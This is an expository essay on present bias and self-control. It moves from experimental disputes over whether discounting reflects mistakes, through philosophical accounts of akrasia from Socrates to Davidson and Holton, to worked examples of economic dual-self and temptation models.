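Researchers on risk had already disagreed about the mirror method. Oprea had asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars, and riskless mirrors of them, such as 10 percent of 25 dollars for certain. People valued the two similarly, which suggested that well-known attitudes to risk were errors too. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed this result to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the typical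 participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as earlier research on risk would predict.

A post on the blog Data Colada explains how confusion could produce the original result: careless people tend to pick answers near the middle of the scale, so they overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that his findings hold among participants who made no mistakes when measured by the average rather than the median.

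A pull towards the middle of the scale also bends the curve in the table above. The critics accept that careless answers can look like a preference, but they doubt that a confusing experiment can show how careless people were in simpler ones. The same doubt applies to the discounting experiment, in which each participant completed 18 lists about delays and 18 about shrinking sums.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested mirrors and measures of confidence with more than 4,000 people choosing between lotteries. They found that people often mistook the riskless mirror tasks for risky ones, and that choices in the two kinds of task became less alike when the instructions stressed the absence of risk. This objection to mirrors is weaker for discounting, because participants who began with the shrinking sums didn't know that questions about delays would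 follow, and the main comparison used only the task that each person did first.

Bernheim and colleagues also asked people why they were unsure of their choices. For half of the doubtful choices between lotteries, the main reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. Only 22 percent of the main reasons implied that the person thought they could have chosen better.

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. In 74 percent of the cases where not knowing the outcome was the main reason, people said it made them unsure which lottery they preferred, the kind of doubt the measure is meant to capture. Enke and Graeber still think that hyperbolic discounting over money is a mistake, because the evidence from doubt, inconsistency, mirrors and added complexity all supports this, but they concede that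 they have sometimes used the word "mistake" loosely. A person who does not know exactly how impatient they are may answer sensibly given that ignorance, and their answers would then be neither a mistake nor a sign of a steep preference for the present.

### The certainty of the present

Yoram Halevy has proposed instead that people favour the present because it is certain and the future is not. Those who dislike even a little uncertainty will favour it whether or not they care about immediacy itself.

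Suppose that a promised reward has a 20 percent chance of falling through on each day of waiting, and a person can have 3 units now or 4 tomorrow. The choice is between 3 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4, which is worth 3.2 on average. Suppose also that the person gives every uncertain reward a tenth less weight than its probability warrants. They then value the 4 units at 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88, so they take the 3. If both rewards are delayed by three more days, both are uncertain. The person values the 3 units at 0.9 × 0.51 × 3 = 1.38 and the 4 units at 0.9 × 0.41 × 4 = 1.48, so they choose to wait for the 4. If neither reward has fallen through three days later, the 3 units are certain and the person takes them after all.

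This is the beta-delta model with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, so we can't use choices between dated rewards to distinguish the two explanations. Unlike errors of calculation, a taste for certainty produces real preference reversals.

Adding a risk to both rewards separates the explanations. If a coin toss decides whether the person gets anything, neither reward is certain, so someone who only cares about certainty should wait for the 4 units. Someone who cares about immediacy should still take the 3.

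Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, describes a 1995 experiment in which Keren and Roelofsma offered people a hypothetical sum of money now or a sum 10 percent larger in four weeks. Eighty-two percent took the money now, but when both payments were 26 weeks further away, only 37 percent took the sooner one. When every payment had just a 50 percent chance of arriving, 39 percent took the sooner payment if it was immediate and 33 percent if it was 26 weeks away, so present bias had almost disappeared.

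In Reddinger's own experiment with real work, β was 0.895 when each decision had a 10 percent chance of taking effect and 0.281 when the decision was certain to take effect. A fixed weight on immediacy can't explain that gap. Arithmetic errors probably don't explain it either, because the bias was larger in the certain version, which was also simpler. But people may have thought less about the work ahead when a decision probably wouldn't count.

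Doubts about payment can't be the whole explanation either. Enke and colleagues told participants to assume that the hypothetical payments would certainly arrive, and the food vouchers appeared in people's accounts within ten hours, regardless of when they became valid. People still favoured the present in both cases. They could have been unsure whether they would want a takeaway in a particular week next year, but that is not a doubt about payment.

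### Work, commitment and temptation

Enke and colleagues leave open whether errors also distort choices about consumption and work, which are no simpler than choices about money. But the pull towards a middle value doesn't readily explain why people revise their plans. Participants in the study by Augenblick and colleagues faced the same calculation in advance and on the day, so errors that depend on the length of the wait should have been the same both times. Yet on the day, they chose to do less of the work due then than they had planned.

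New information could still explain such a cut. According to Cerrone and colleagues, Strack and Taubinsky showed in 2026 that the rankings people reveal in these experiments fit many different assumptions about what they learned between the two decisions. Measuring how strongly people prefer one option, for example in money, can narrow down these assumptions. Cerrone and colleagues did this with a range of wages and still found present bias over work.

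Not every experiment on effort finds widespread present bias. In *Task completion without commitment*, 50 of 82 participants were time-consistent in every test. Among them, 29 always did the task on the first day they could, however much extra effort it took. The beta-delta model can describe such people only with a β above 1, which is the opposite of present bias.

Errors and conflicting preferences also call for different remedies. Someone who fears a miscalculation has reason to seek advice, and Enke and Graeber found that doubtful participants were twice as likely to change a decision to follow professional economists' advice. Someone who expects to want the wrong thing on Saturday has reason to restrict Saturday's choices, which fits the demand for binding plans among Augenblick and colleagues' more present-biased participants. A taste for certainty could also explain that demand, because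 a sophisticated person with that taste would foresee their own reversals.

Demand for commitment is an imperfect sign of conflict, though. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Carrera and others in which making people more aware of their own bias reduced this demand. If only people who foresaw their reversals wanted commitment, greater awareness should have increased demand.

Cerrone and colleagues also cite Toussaert's finding that people may remove a tempting option even when they expect to resist it. This makes sense if they find resisting it unpleasant. Neither errors of calculation nor a preference for certainty would explain it, since they already expect to make the choice they want.

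## Can people act against what they judge best?

Present bias, errors of calculation and a taste for certainty could each explain why people break their plans, but they leave open what a person thinks at the moment of giving in. Suppose a man who has given up smoking lights a cigarette at a party. He may have changed his mind and now think that one cigarette is worth it. He may have a craving so strong that he would smoke whatever he thought. Or he may think, even as he lights the cigarette, that it would be better not to smoke, be quite able to stop, and smoke anyway. Philosophers call this last case akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. An onlooker might not be able to tell the three cases apart.

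Akrasia is freely acting against one's own best judgment. If it never happens, a person's free actions always show what they think best at that moment, and one ranking of their options that shifts over time may be enough to describe that person. If it does happen, a person can hold one ranking and act on another at the same time.

### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates denies that akrasia, acting against one's better judgment, is possible. Most people think that someone can know what is best and fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates argues that pleasures are bad only when they bring greater pains later or prevent greater pleasures. He infers that pleasure is the good, and that people who call a pleasure bad are comparing amounts of pleasure and pain. Being "overcome by pleasure" would then mean knowingly accepting a larger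 evil for a smaller good. Socrates finds this absurd and concludes that the person must have misjudged the amounts, because pleasures, like visible objects, seem bigger when they are near. An "art of measurement" would correct the illusion, and people who lack it give in through ignorance.

On Socrates' account, the smoker makes a mistake because the cigarette is near. Enke and colleagues also think people make mistakes about delayed payments, but they attribute these to the difficulty of the calculation. For his argument to work, Socrates has to assume that people always want most what they believe is worth most, and he hardly defends this. If the smoker can want the cigarette more than he thinks it is worth, he can judge its value correctly and still light it.

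Aristotle tries to keep both Socrates' argument and the common opinion. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he contrasts the self-indulgent person, who thinks he should always pursue the present pleasure, with the person who lacks self-control, who pursues it though he doesn't think he should. He also distinguishes two senses of "knowing", since someone can have knowledge without using it, as a geometer does when asleep. Aristotle thinks strong desire puts people in a state like sleep, madness or drunkenness. The smoker has the general belief that he should not smoke, but he fails to apply it to the cigarette in his hand. Another belief, that cigarettes are pleasant, is active in him, and his appetite leads him to smoke.

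The smoker might object that he was saying "I really shouldn't" as he lit up. Aristotle answers that saying the words doesn't show he was using the knowledge, since a drunk man can recite Empedocles and people in this state speak like actors. He grants that Socrates was in a sense right, because desire never overpowers knowledge in the full sense. But unless we can tell whether a person was using their knowledge from something other than the act itself, no case could count against this view.

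### Davidson's puzzle

The modern debate began with R. M. Hare, who agreed with Socrates. He argued in 1952 that the judgment "I ought to do this" entails a command to oneself, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare allowed only two explanations of apparent akrasia: either the person can't resist, or by "ought" they mean only that other people would disapprove. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a case that seems to fit neither. An ice cream dessert at a college dinner is cut into one portion per person, and Austin is tempted to take two and does. He doesn't snatch them or lose control, and he wrote that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

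In 1970 Donald Davidson set out the problem as three principles. The first two appear in the encyclopedia entry, and MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for a philosophy course add the third:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes they are free to do either, they will do the first if they intentionally do either.
2. If a person judges it better to do one thing than another, they want to do it more.
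3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that another would be better and believing themselves free to do it.

Each principle seems true, but they conflict in the smoker's case. He judges it better not to smoke, so by the second principle he wants to abstain more than he wants to smoke. He believes he is free to do either, so by the first he will not smoke, but by the third he sometimes does.

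Davidson kept all three principles by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. A smoker can judge that smoking is better in light of the pleasure, and that not smoking is better in light of the risk to his lungs. He can also weigh everything he thinks relevant and judge that, in light of all of it, not smoking is better. These judgments are all conditional, because they concern what a given set of reasons supports. Even the last differs from the all-out judgment that not smoking is better, just as a detective can think that all the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it. Davidson's second principle concerns only all-out judgments. The akratic smoker judges conditionally, on all his reasons, that not smoking is better, but he does not make that judgment all-out. As Tenenbaum explains, he makes the opposite all-out judgment, that smoking is better.

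The smoker doesn't contradict himself, since neither judgment implies that the other is false. Davidson still thought him irrational for violating what he called the principle of continence, that you should do what you judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The smoker has a reason to smoke but, in his own judgment, no adequate reason to smoke rather than not.

Michael Bratman tested this solution in 1979 with the example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam has already drawn the conclusion his reasons support. Davidson has to deny this, and his only ground is that Sam is drinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers think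 Davidson failed to show how weakness of will is possible. His account does allow for a milder failing, in which people don't draw the conclusion their reasons support.

### Weakness or compulsion?

Anyone who takes Sam at his word has to explain why he is not simply unable to stop. Gary Watson doubted that this could be done. If the smoker gave in because he decided that resisting was not worth the effort, he changed his mind about what is best. If he tried to resist but misjudged how much effort he needed, his fault is misjudgment and not weakness. The only explanation left seems to be that he could not resist, which is how people describe compulsion. Watson concluded that weak and compulsive people both lack control when they act, but for different reasons. The weak person has failed to develop ordinary capacities for self-control, while the compulsive person has a desire that even those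 capacities would not master.

Alfred Mele replied by rejecting Davidson's second principle. In his 1987 book *Irrationality*, he argued that the motivational force of a want may not match how highly the person values its object. For example, a reward can motivate someone more strongly than they think it deserves because it is within reach. Such a want need not be irresistible. The smoker could have gone outside for air or thought about his lungs until the craving passed. If he knew this and did neither, inability does not obviously explain what he did. Watson could still ask why the smoker did neither, and offer the same choice of answers.

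In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a roundtable on the Brains Blog, the philosopher Neil Levy suggests an everyday test of whether someone acts freely. Nessa thinks she ought to work on a paper but watches Netflix. She would have worked if someone had paid her or if there had been less to watch, and she has sometimes worked on similar evenings. So her behaviour responds to reasons, unlike a tic. This shows that she can resist given a further incentive, but Watson questioned whether people can resist on the strength of their judgment alone.

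Gorman, in *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, distinguishes the two by how the person regards the desire, rather than by how resistible it is. A weak-willed person, on reflection, sees at least some value in satisfying the desire, while a person acting compulsively wants only to be rid of it. By this standard, a smoker who savours the cigarette is weak-willed, and one who smokes only to quiet an urge he cares nothing for is compulsive, even if the two urges are equally strong.

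### Broken resolutions and ordinary speech

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is revising a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's best judgment, as philosophers had described it. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to hold out against expected temptations. A smoker who thinks it best to quit but keeps smoking and never resolves to stop is akratic, meaning that he acts against his own judgment, but he is not weak-willed. A smoker who resolves to quit, then decides at a party that smoking is fine after all, is weak-willed but not akratic. Holton adds that the revision must be unreasonable, so a runner who breaks a leg and cancels tomorrow's run is not weak-willed.

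His view also affects how much blame a person deserves. If akrasia were a much worse fault than changing one's mind, people could escape blame by persuading themselves that the cigarette was a good idea. Alison McIntyre thinks this ranking is backwards, and that giving in while knowing it is a mistake is usually more rational than giving in and inventing an excuse.

Holton had also claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". When Mele asked students to choose between two descriptions of it, 49 percent picked doing something you believed you shouldn't, and 33 percent picked doing something you had decided not to do. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) doubted that people are good at defining their own words, so they tested how people apply the phrase to stories. In one experiment, 97 people read about a dieter eating donuts,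 a wife starting an affair, or a boy who loses his nerve before a football game. In a second, 274 students read about Carl, whose doctor has advised him against skydiving. Participants rated their agreement that the character showed weakness of will from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| What the character acted against | Average, mixed stories | Average, skydiving |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgment and resolution | 5.6 | 4.0 |
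| Judgment only | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Resolution only | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Each kind of failure raised the ratings, but neither alone was enough to make people clearly agree that the person was weak-willed. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept has no strict definition, and that people apply it to cases resembling the typical ones, in which someone breaks a resolution they still think right. They suspected that the skydiving scores were lower because Carl did nothing bad. In a third experiment, Phil resolves to stay in and read, but gives in and goes out with friends. People were more ready to call him weak-willed when the friends planned to pick fights with immigrants than when they planned to watch a film, so calling someone weak-willed partly expresses disapproval.

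These results are evidence about how people talk. The researchers told participants what each character judged best, so the answers can't show whether anyone is ever in Sam's state.

### What a hyperbolic reversal explains

Suppose someone plans on Monday to wait for 100 units on Sunday, but on Saturday takes 60 instead. Under hyperbolic discounting, each option has one value at each moment, and on Saturday the 60 units have the higher value. If judging an option best just means giving it the highest discounted value, this person has changed their mind by Saturday and is not acting against a judgment they still hold. They have still shown weakness of will in Holton's sense if they had resolved to wait. Nora Heinzelmann points out in the Brains Blog roundtable that economists' models make preference, value and choice coincide by definition, so the models cannot describe someone who chooses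 one thing while valuing another more.

The same numbers can describe akrasia if the person has a second ranking. Suppose their judgment ignores the delay and compares 100 with 60, while their motivation follows the hyperbolic curve and compares 50 with 60. On Saturday they judge it best to wait, but take the 60. On this account, which is Mele's, the curve describes only motivation. Someone whose judgment had shifted along with their motivation would make the same choices on every day of the week, and would differ only in what they thought or said on Saturday. Levy warns that people have patchy access to their own judgments. They may report what they think they ought to do on moral or prudential grounds, and mistake that for their judgment of what is best all things considered.

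Levy thinks that in many cases a person's judgment of what is best shifts. When a cue such as the smell of smoke signals an unexpected reward, the brain registers that the world is better than it predicted. It can remove this error by revising its model of the world, and the person then judges that this is an occasion for smoking. Levy bases this on research into dopamine and drug addiction, and calls its extension to ordinary temptation doubly speculative. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) explains that Holton's account also treats resolutions as a defence against such shifts.

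Discounting does not explain every preference reversal. In a well-known experiment, a child can have one marshmallow now or wait for two. Say the child values one marshmallow now at 1 and two marshmallows after D minutes at 2/(1 + kD). A child who starts waiting must value the two at more than 1, and that value grows as D shrinks. On this model, a child who begins to wait should never give up partway, yet some do. Heinzelmann (2024), in *Précis zu Weakness of Will and Delay Discounting*, instead uses a model in which rewards may come sooner or later than expected, or not at all. She treats weak will as a bias that people may not notice, like an optical illusion, and names the *Protagoras* as a forerunner.

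### Does dividing the mind help?

Plato later gave a different explanation of such conflicts in the *Republic*. He starts from the principle that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. A thirsty man may be unwilling to drink, so one part of his soul must draw him to the water and another must hold him back. Plato calls these parts appetite and reason. He adds a third part, spirit, through the story of Leontius, who longed to look at some corpses by the city wall, was disgusted with himself, and at last ran up and told his own eyes to take their fill. Leontius was angry at his own desire, so Plato concludes that spirit is distinct from appetite.

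The argument that the self has parts helps explain how a person can judge one thing best and desire another. It does less to explain why the person acts on the desire. If appetite simply overpowers reason, reason is compelled. If reason could have resisted but gave in, reason itself is akratic and would need parts of its own. If each part does what it ranks highest, no part is akratic, but the argument still has to explain how the acts of one part count as the free choice of the whole person.

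Davidson later used a more limited division of the mind. *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* repeats his example of a man who moves a branch off a park path, worries on the way home that it is now more dangerous, and returns to put it back although he judges this not worth the trouble. The worry gives him a reason to return. It also makes him disregard his principle of acting on his best judgment, but gives him no reason to think the principle wrong. Davidson held that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it only if the two belong to partly separate parts of the mind. Amen defends this view in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* against John Heil, who finds it implausible and thinks other models explain irrationality without it.

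Dividing the self explains more if it comes with an independent account of which part takes control. Julia Haas offers one at the roundtable, drawing on neuroscience. She distinguishes a hardwired system, a habitual one and a deliberative one, and suggests that control goes to whichever has predicted most accurately in that kind of situation. Someone who has always smoked with a drink has a very reliable habit, so the habit may win even while the deliberative system ranks not smoking higher. The account also fits Davidson's case of a man in bed who judges that he should stay there and sleep, but gets up to brush his teeth. Steep discounting would not explain this case, because no reward is close at hand.

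Zina Ward cautions in the same discussion that such a view "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". Agnes Moors, a psychologist, reports that the evidence for habits that operate without any goal in humans is weak, and that five recent attempts to produce them in the laboratory failed. She thinks the smoker has two goals, perhaps relief from stress and good health, and acts on the first because a cigarette is more certain to bring relief now than abstaining is to prevent illness later. If so, separate systems aren't needed to explain his smoking, but he may also have been mistaken about what he judged best.

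Divided-mind accounts often treat the part that judges as the person and the rest as interference. Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily counts against this. Emily believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgment. Her talents don't suit chemistry, so Arpaly thinks she acts rationally. On Arpaly's view, Emily's judgment was just one belief among many. Jeff Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) explains akrasia by multiplicity within a person, and likewise argues that akratic acts are often irrational or blameworthy but need not be. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning was still faulty when she left, because she believed she had most reason to stay.

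## How do planner-doer and other two-self models explain self-control?

Economists have tried to use equations to specify what each part of a divided person wants and what the person loses when one part restrains the other. One case they want to explain is a dinner at which Richard Thaler took a bowl of cashews away from his guests before they could spoil their appetites. In an article for Chicago Booth, he recalls that the guests were pleased, although any of them could have stopped eating. Someone who always follows one fixed ranking of their options would never benefit from having an option removed.

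### Successive selves and a report due in four weeks

Economists developed Strotz's idea into a game between a person's successive selves. Each self controls only what the person does in its own period. It has beta-delta preferences and chooses the best action given what it expects later selves to do.

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a person who has four weeks to write a report and must miss a Saturday film to do it. The films get better each week, so missing them costs 3, 5, 8 and then 13 units of enjoyment. The report earns the same reward at work whenever the person writes it, so only the costs matter. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the player in any week writes the report at once if

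cost now ≤ 1/2 × cost in the week when the person would otherwise write it

A time-consistent person (β = 1) writes in week 1. The table shows what the others do, worked out backwards from the deadline as with the unpleasant task earlier.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | Has to write | Has to write |
| 3 | 8 | Expects to write in week 4, which counts as 6.5: waits | Expects week 4, 6.5: waits |
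| 2 | 5 | Expects week 3, 4: waits | Expects week 4, 6.5: writes |
| 1 | 3 | Expects week 2, 2.5: waits | Expects week 2, 2.5: waits |

The naive person puts the report off three times and misses the best film. The sophisticated person writes it in week 2. They can safely see the first film because they know their week-2 self will do the work rather than leave it until week 4.

A sophisticated person's choice can depend on details far in the future. If the deadline moves to week 5, when the film is worth 21, the person would wait in week 4, write in week 3 and wait in week 2. In week 1, they therefore compare writing now, at a cost of 3, with writing in week 3, at a cost they count as 4. They write in week 1, which is earlier than they would have without the extra week.

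Sophisticated people may even act before a time-consistent person would. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 units if the person writes it on Friday night and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday. The sports broadcasts they would miss are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday. The sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. On Friday, they value later costs and benefits at half, so a Sunday paper is worth 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 to them and a Friday paper 6 − 3 = 3. They therefore write a worse paper on Friday to stop themselves from writing it on Sunday.

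Foresight can leave a person much worse off when the activity is a treat. Suppose the person instead has one free ticket for the same four films. A time-consistent person sees the last one, worth 13. A naive person intends to do the same but gives in at week 3 and sees the film worth 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in at week 3, concludes that they would also give in at week 2, and so uses the ticket on the first film, worth 3.

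O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when costs are immediate, even a tiny present bias can hurt a naive person badly, while a sophisticated person loses little. For example, if a chore gets 5 percent harder every week, a naive person with β = 0.94 weighs the effort of doing it next week as 0.94 × 1.05 = 0.987 of the effort of doing it now, so they always plan to do it next week. After a year the chore is more than 12 times as hard.

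### The planner and the doers

The players in this game can influence their successors only through what they leave them to choose from. Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, gave the person a way to exert control in the moment. Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in a working paper with the same title, had presented this as Strotz's model with the missing means of control added. The planner cares about enjoyment over the whole life. A series of doers each act in one period and care only about enjoyment in that period:

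doer in period t: maximize z(c_t)

planner: maximize z(c_1) + z(c_2) + ... + z(c_T)

where c_t is spending in period t and z is the enjoyment it brings.

Thaler and Shefrin compare the conflict between planner and doer to the one between a firm's owners and its managers. Owners cannot make every decision, and managers have aims of their own. Owners can change the managers' incentives, for example by paying them according to profits, or they can set rules that limit what they may do. Likewise, the planner can use willpower to make spending less attractive to the doer, or impose rules such as "never borrow".

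Suppose someone has 300 dollars for three weeks, and their enjoyment each week is the square root of what they spend. The planner wants them to spend 100 dollars a week, which gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 units of enjoyment. Without restraint, the first doer spends everything, which gives √300 = 17.3 units and leaves nothing for the later doers.

The planner might make the doer feel 0.05 units of guilt for each dollar spent. The doer then stops at 100 dollars, because another dollar would bring no more enjoyment than guilt. But the doer feels 5 units of guilt in each of the first two weeks, which reduces the total from 30 units to 20, and no other level of guilt per dollar brings it much above 21. A weekly limit of 100 dollars keeps the total at 30 if the rest of the money is out of reach, because the doer then needs no guilt to stop spending.

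In Strotz's model, a person's impatience is fixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that in the planner-doer model, how much self-control people show depends on how hard they find it, so it can differ between people and situations. The model also explains why people with the same aims might prefer different tools. For example, a spending limit of 100 dollars is no help in a week when the car breaks down. Embrey's *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (2019) reports that Amador, Werning and Angeletos later studied people who must leave room for needs they can't predict, and found that a minimum-savings rule is best in a large class of situations.

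Embrey reports the objection that models of this type require a person's disposition to change abruptly between decisions. The person is far-sighted when setting the rule and short-sighted when spending, and the theory assumes this switch without explaining it.

### A long-run self that pays for restraint

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, offer an explanation of why preferences switch. Their long-run self lives through every period, and each short-run self lives through only one. Both enjoy the same things in the present, but the short-run self does not care about the future. In each period the long-run self first decides how much restraint to use, which lowers enjoyment for both, and then the short-run self acts. When a decision affects only the future, such as what to eat next month, the short-run self is indifferent, so the long-run self gets its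 way with almost no restraint.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that this game has the same outcome as one person maximizing a single sum. In the simplest version, each period contributes

u − γ × (m − u)

where u is the enjoyment from what the person chooses, m is the enjoyment from the most tempting thing they could have chosen, and γ is the cost of giving up one unit of pleasure now. The person adds up these amounts over time, discounting at a constant rate.

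Suppose a person can have 60 units on Saturday or 100 on Sunday, with no discounting. On Monday neither reward is available, so the person chooses the 100 without any need for restraint. On Saturday, waiting for the 100 requires restraint, which reduces the payoff by 60γ. The person therefore takes the 60 if 100 − 60γ is less than 60, which means γ is above 2/3. The beta-delta model predicts the same reversal when β is below 0.6. In choices like this one, a given γ leads to the same decision as a β equal to 1/(1 + γ).

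The two models predict different weeks for writing the report. In each of the first three weeks, writing means resisting a film, so it lowers utility by 3(1 + γ), 5(1 + γ) and 8(1 + γ) respectively. In week 4 the person has to write, so nothing tempts them and the loss is 13. The loss is always smaller in week 1 than in weeks 2 and 3, so the person writes in week 1 if γ is less than 10/3 and otherwise waits for the deadline. The sophisticated player in O'Donoghue and Rabin's game, by contrast, writes in week 2.

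Fudenberg and Levine regard the game's alternation between writing and waiting as artificial. They acknowledge that some readers think their all-or-nothing prediction is wrong, and reply that in real life what a person gives up by doing a task varies unpredictably, for instance with the weather. The person then waits for a day when the alternative to working is dull enough, and the harder self-control is, the duller the alternative has to be. Fudenberg and Levine knew of no experiment that could settle the matter.

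### Cake, fruit salad and a seven-digit number

If restraint takes mental effort, it should be harder for someone whose mind is busy. Fudenberg and Levine apply their model to an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999. Participants memorized either a two-digit or a seven-digit number, then walked to another room to report it. On the way, they chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the desserts in front of them, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When participants saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

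To explain this, Fudenberg and Levine drop the assumption that each unit of forgone pleasure adds the same strain. They assume instead that mental load and forgone pleasure draw on the same resources, and that each extra demand adds more strain than the last. Suppose strain is the square of the sum of the load and the pleasure forgone, cake is 2 units more enjoyable in the moment, and fruit is worth 10 more overall before subtracting strain. With a load of 1, choosing fruit raises the strain from 1 to 3² = 9, an increase of 8, so the person picks fruit. With a load of 3, it raises the strain from 9 to 25, an increase of 16, so they pick cake.

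The beta-delta model can explain the result if β falls when people are busy. Fudenberg and Levine concede that this is roughly equivalent to their model but find their own version more natural. The experiment tested distraction during a single choice, so it is weaker evidence for another idea they draw on, that self-control is a limited resource that people use up.

Rising costs of restraint have another consequence, illustrated here with an example based on Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. Broccoli is worth 10 overall but gives no immediate pleasure, frozen yogurt is worth 7 and gives 1 unit of immediate pleasure, and ice cream is worth 0 and gives 3. The cost of restraint is the square of the immediate pleasure forgone.

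| Available | Broccoli | Yogurt | Ice cream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli and yogurt | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 | | Broccoli |
| All three | 10 − 9 = 1 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 0 | Yogurt |

The person never eats the ice cream, but its presence makes them switch from broccoli to yogurt. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom under which adding an option someone doesn't choose does not change their choice among the others. If the effort of self-control rose in proportion to the pleasure forgone, ice cream would make broccoli and yogurt harder to choose by the same amount, and the person would not switch.

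### When resisting is worth the attention

Benhabib and Bisin (2002), in *Modelling Internal Commitment Mechanisms and Self-Control*, assume that the cost of restraint is fixed. They base their model on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. Reading the word is automatic, and naming the colour takes longer because the person has to keep the goal in mind and suppress the habit. Benhabib and Bisin suggest that self-control works in the same way. An impulse would lead the person to spend more than planned, and they override it only if

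enjoyment under the plan − enjoyment under the impulse > b

where both sides of the subtraction include later periods and b is the cost of paying attention to the goal.

Suppose someone has 100 dollars for two days, enjoyment is again the square root of spending, and b = 1. The plan of 50 dollars a day gives 14.1 units. An impulse to spend 64 on the first day gives 8 + 6 = 14, so resisting would gain only 0.1, which is less than b, and the person gives in. An impulse to spend all 100 gives 10, so resisting would gain 4.1, which is more than b, and the person resists.

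Benhabib and Bisin's model predicts that people give in to small temptations and resist large ones. When temptations are larger, people exercise control more often but set less ambitious savings goals, because they expect to need more effort. Benhabib and Bisin also find that a crude goal, such as saving a constant share of wealth, can work better than one that adjusts to interest rates, because it is easier to keep in mind. No one had yet tested whether self-control works as it does in the Stroop task, so they proposed brain-imaging experiments to test this.

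### One agent who dislikes temptation

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained self-control in 2001 without any second self. They start from what a person thinks of menus, meaning sets of options from which the person will choose later. Ordinarily, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Gul and Pesendorfer let a menu be worth less if it contains something tempting. From axioms about how people rank menus, they derived the formula

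value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

Here u is how good an item is, leaving temptation aside, and v is how tempting it is. When the time comes to choose, the person takes the item with the highest u + v. Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and cake has u = 4 and v = 4.

| Menu | Salad, u + v | Cake, u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | | 0 | 10 |
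| Cake only | | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Salad and cake | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The person chooses salad from the mixed menu, but would give up as much as 4 units to have the cake removed, because resisting it lowers their utility by that much. If the cake were more tempting, with v = 8, it would score 12 and the person would eat it. The mixed menu would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as cake alone.

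In the game between successive selves, a person who expects to choose the salad would pay nothing to remove the cake. Toussaert's finding that people may remove a temptation they expect to resist supports models in which resisting is unpleasant. These models also fit the cashew example, since the guests may have been glad to stop having to resist. Fudenberg and Levine use the same idea to explain why some smokers buy single packs although cartons are cheaper. They warn that if shops could sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, some of these smokers would stock up, face more temptation at home and smoke more.

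One of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms requires a combination of two menus to be worth no more than the better menu and no less than the worse. But someone who does not know whether they will crave chocolate or crisps may sensibly prefer a menu of salad and chocolate, or one of salad and crisps, to a menu with all three. The axiom rules out this preference. So does Fudenberg and Levine's main model, because it assumes that the long-run self knows what will tempt the short-run self.

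The simplest version of Fudenberg and Levine's model satisfies all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. Bénabou and Pycia proved that Gul and Pesendorfer's theory can be rewritten as a planner-doer model, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Embrey concludes that most dual-self models are formally equivalent to models with one self. If so, choices alone often can't show whether a person has two selves or one self who dislikes temptation.

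| Model | Cost of resisting a temptation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Successive selves | None | A naive person delays again and again, and a sophisticated one may act before a time-consistent person would |
| Planner and doers | Guilt or effort, unless a rule does the work | People run their lives by general rules, as firms do |
| Fudenberg and Levine | Rises with the pleasure forgone and with mental load | Distraction weakens self-control, and an option nobody chooses can change the choice |
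| Benhabib and Bisin | Fixed | People resist large temptations and give in to small ones |
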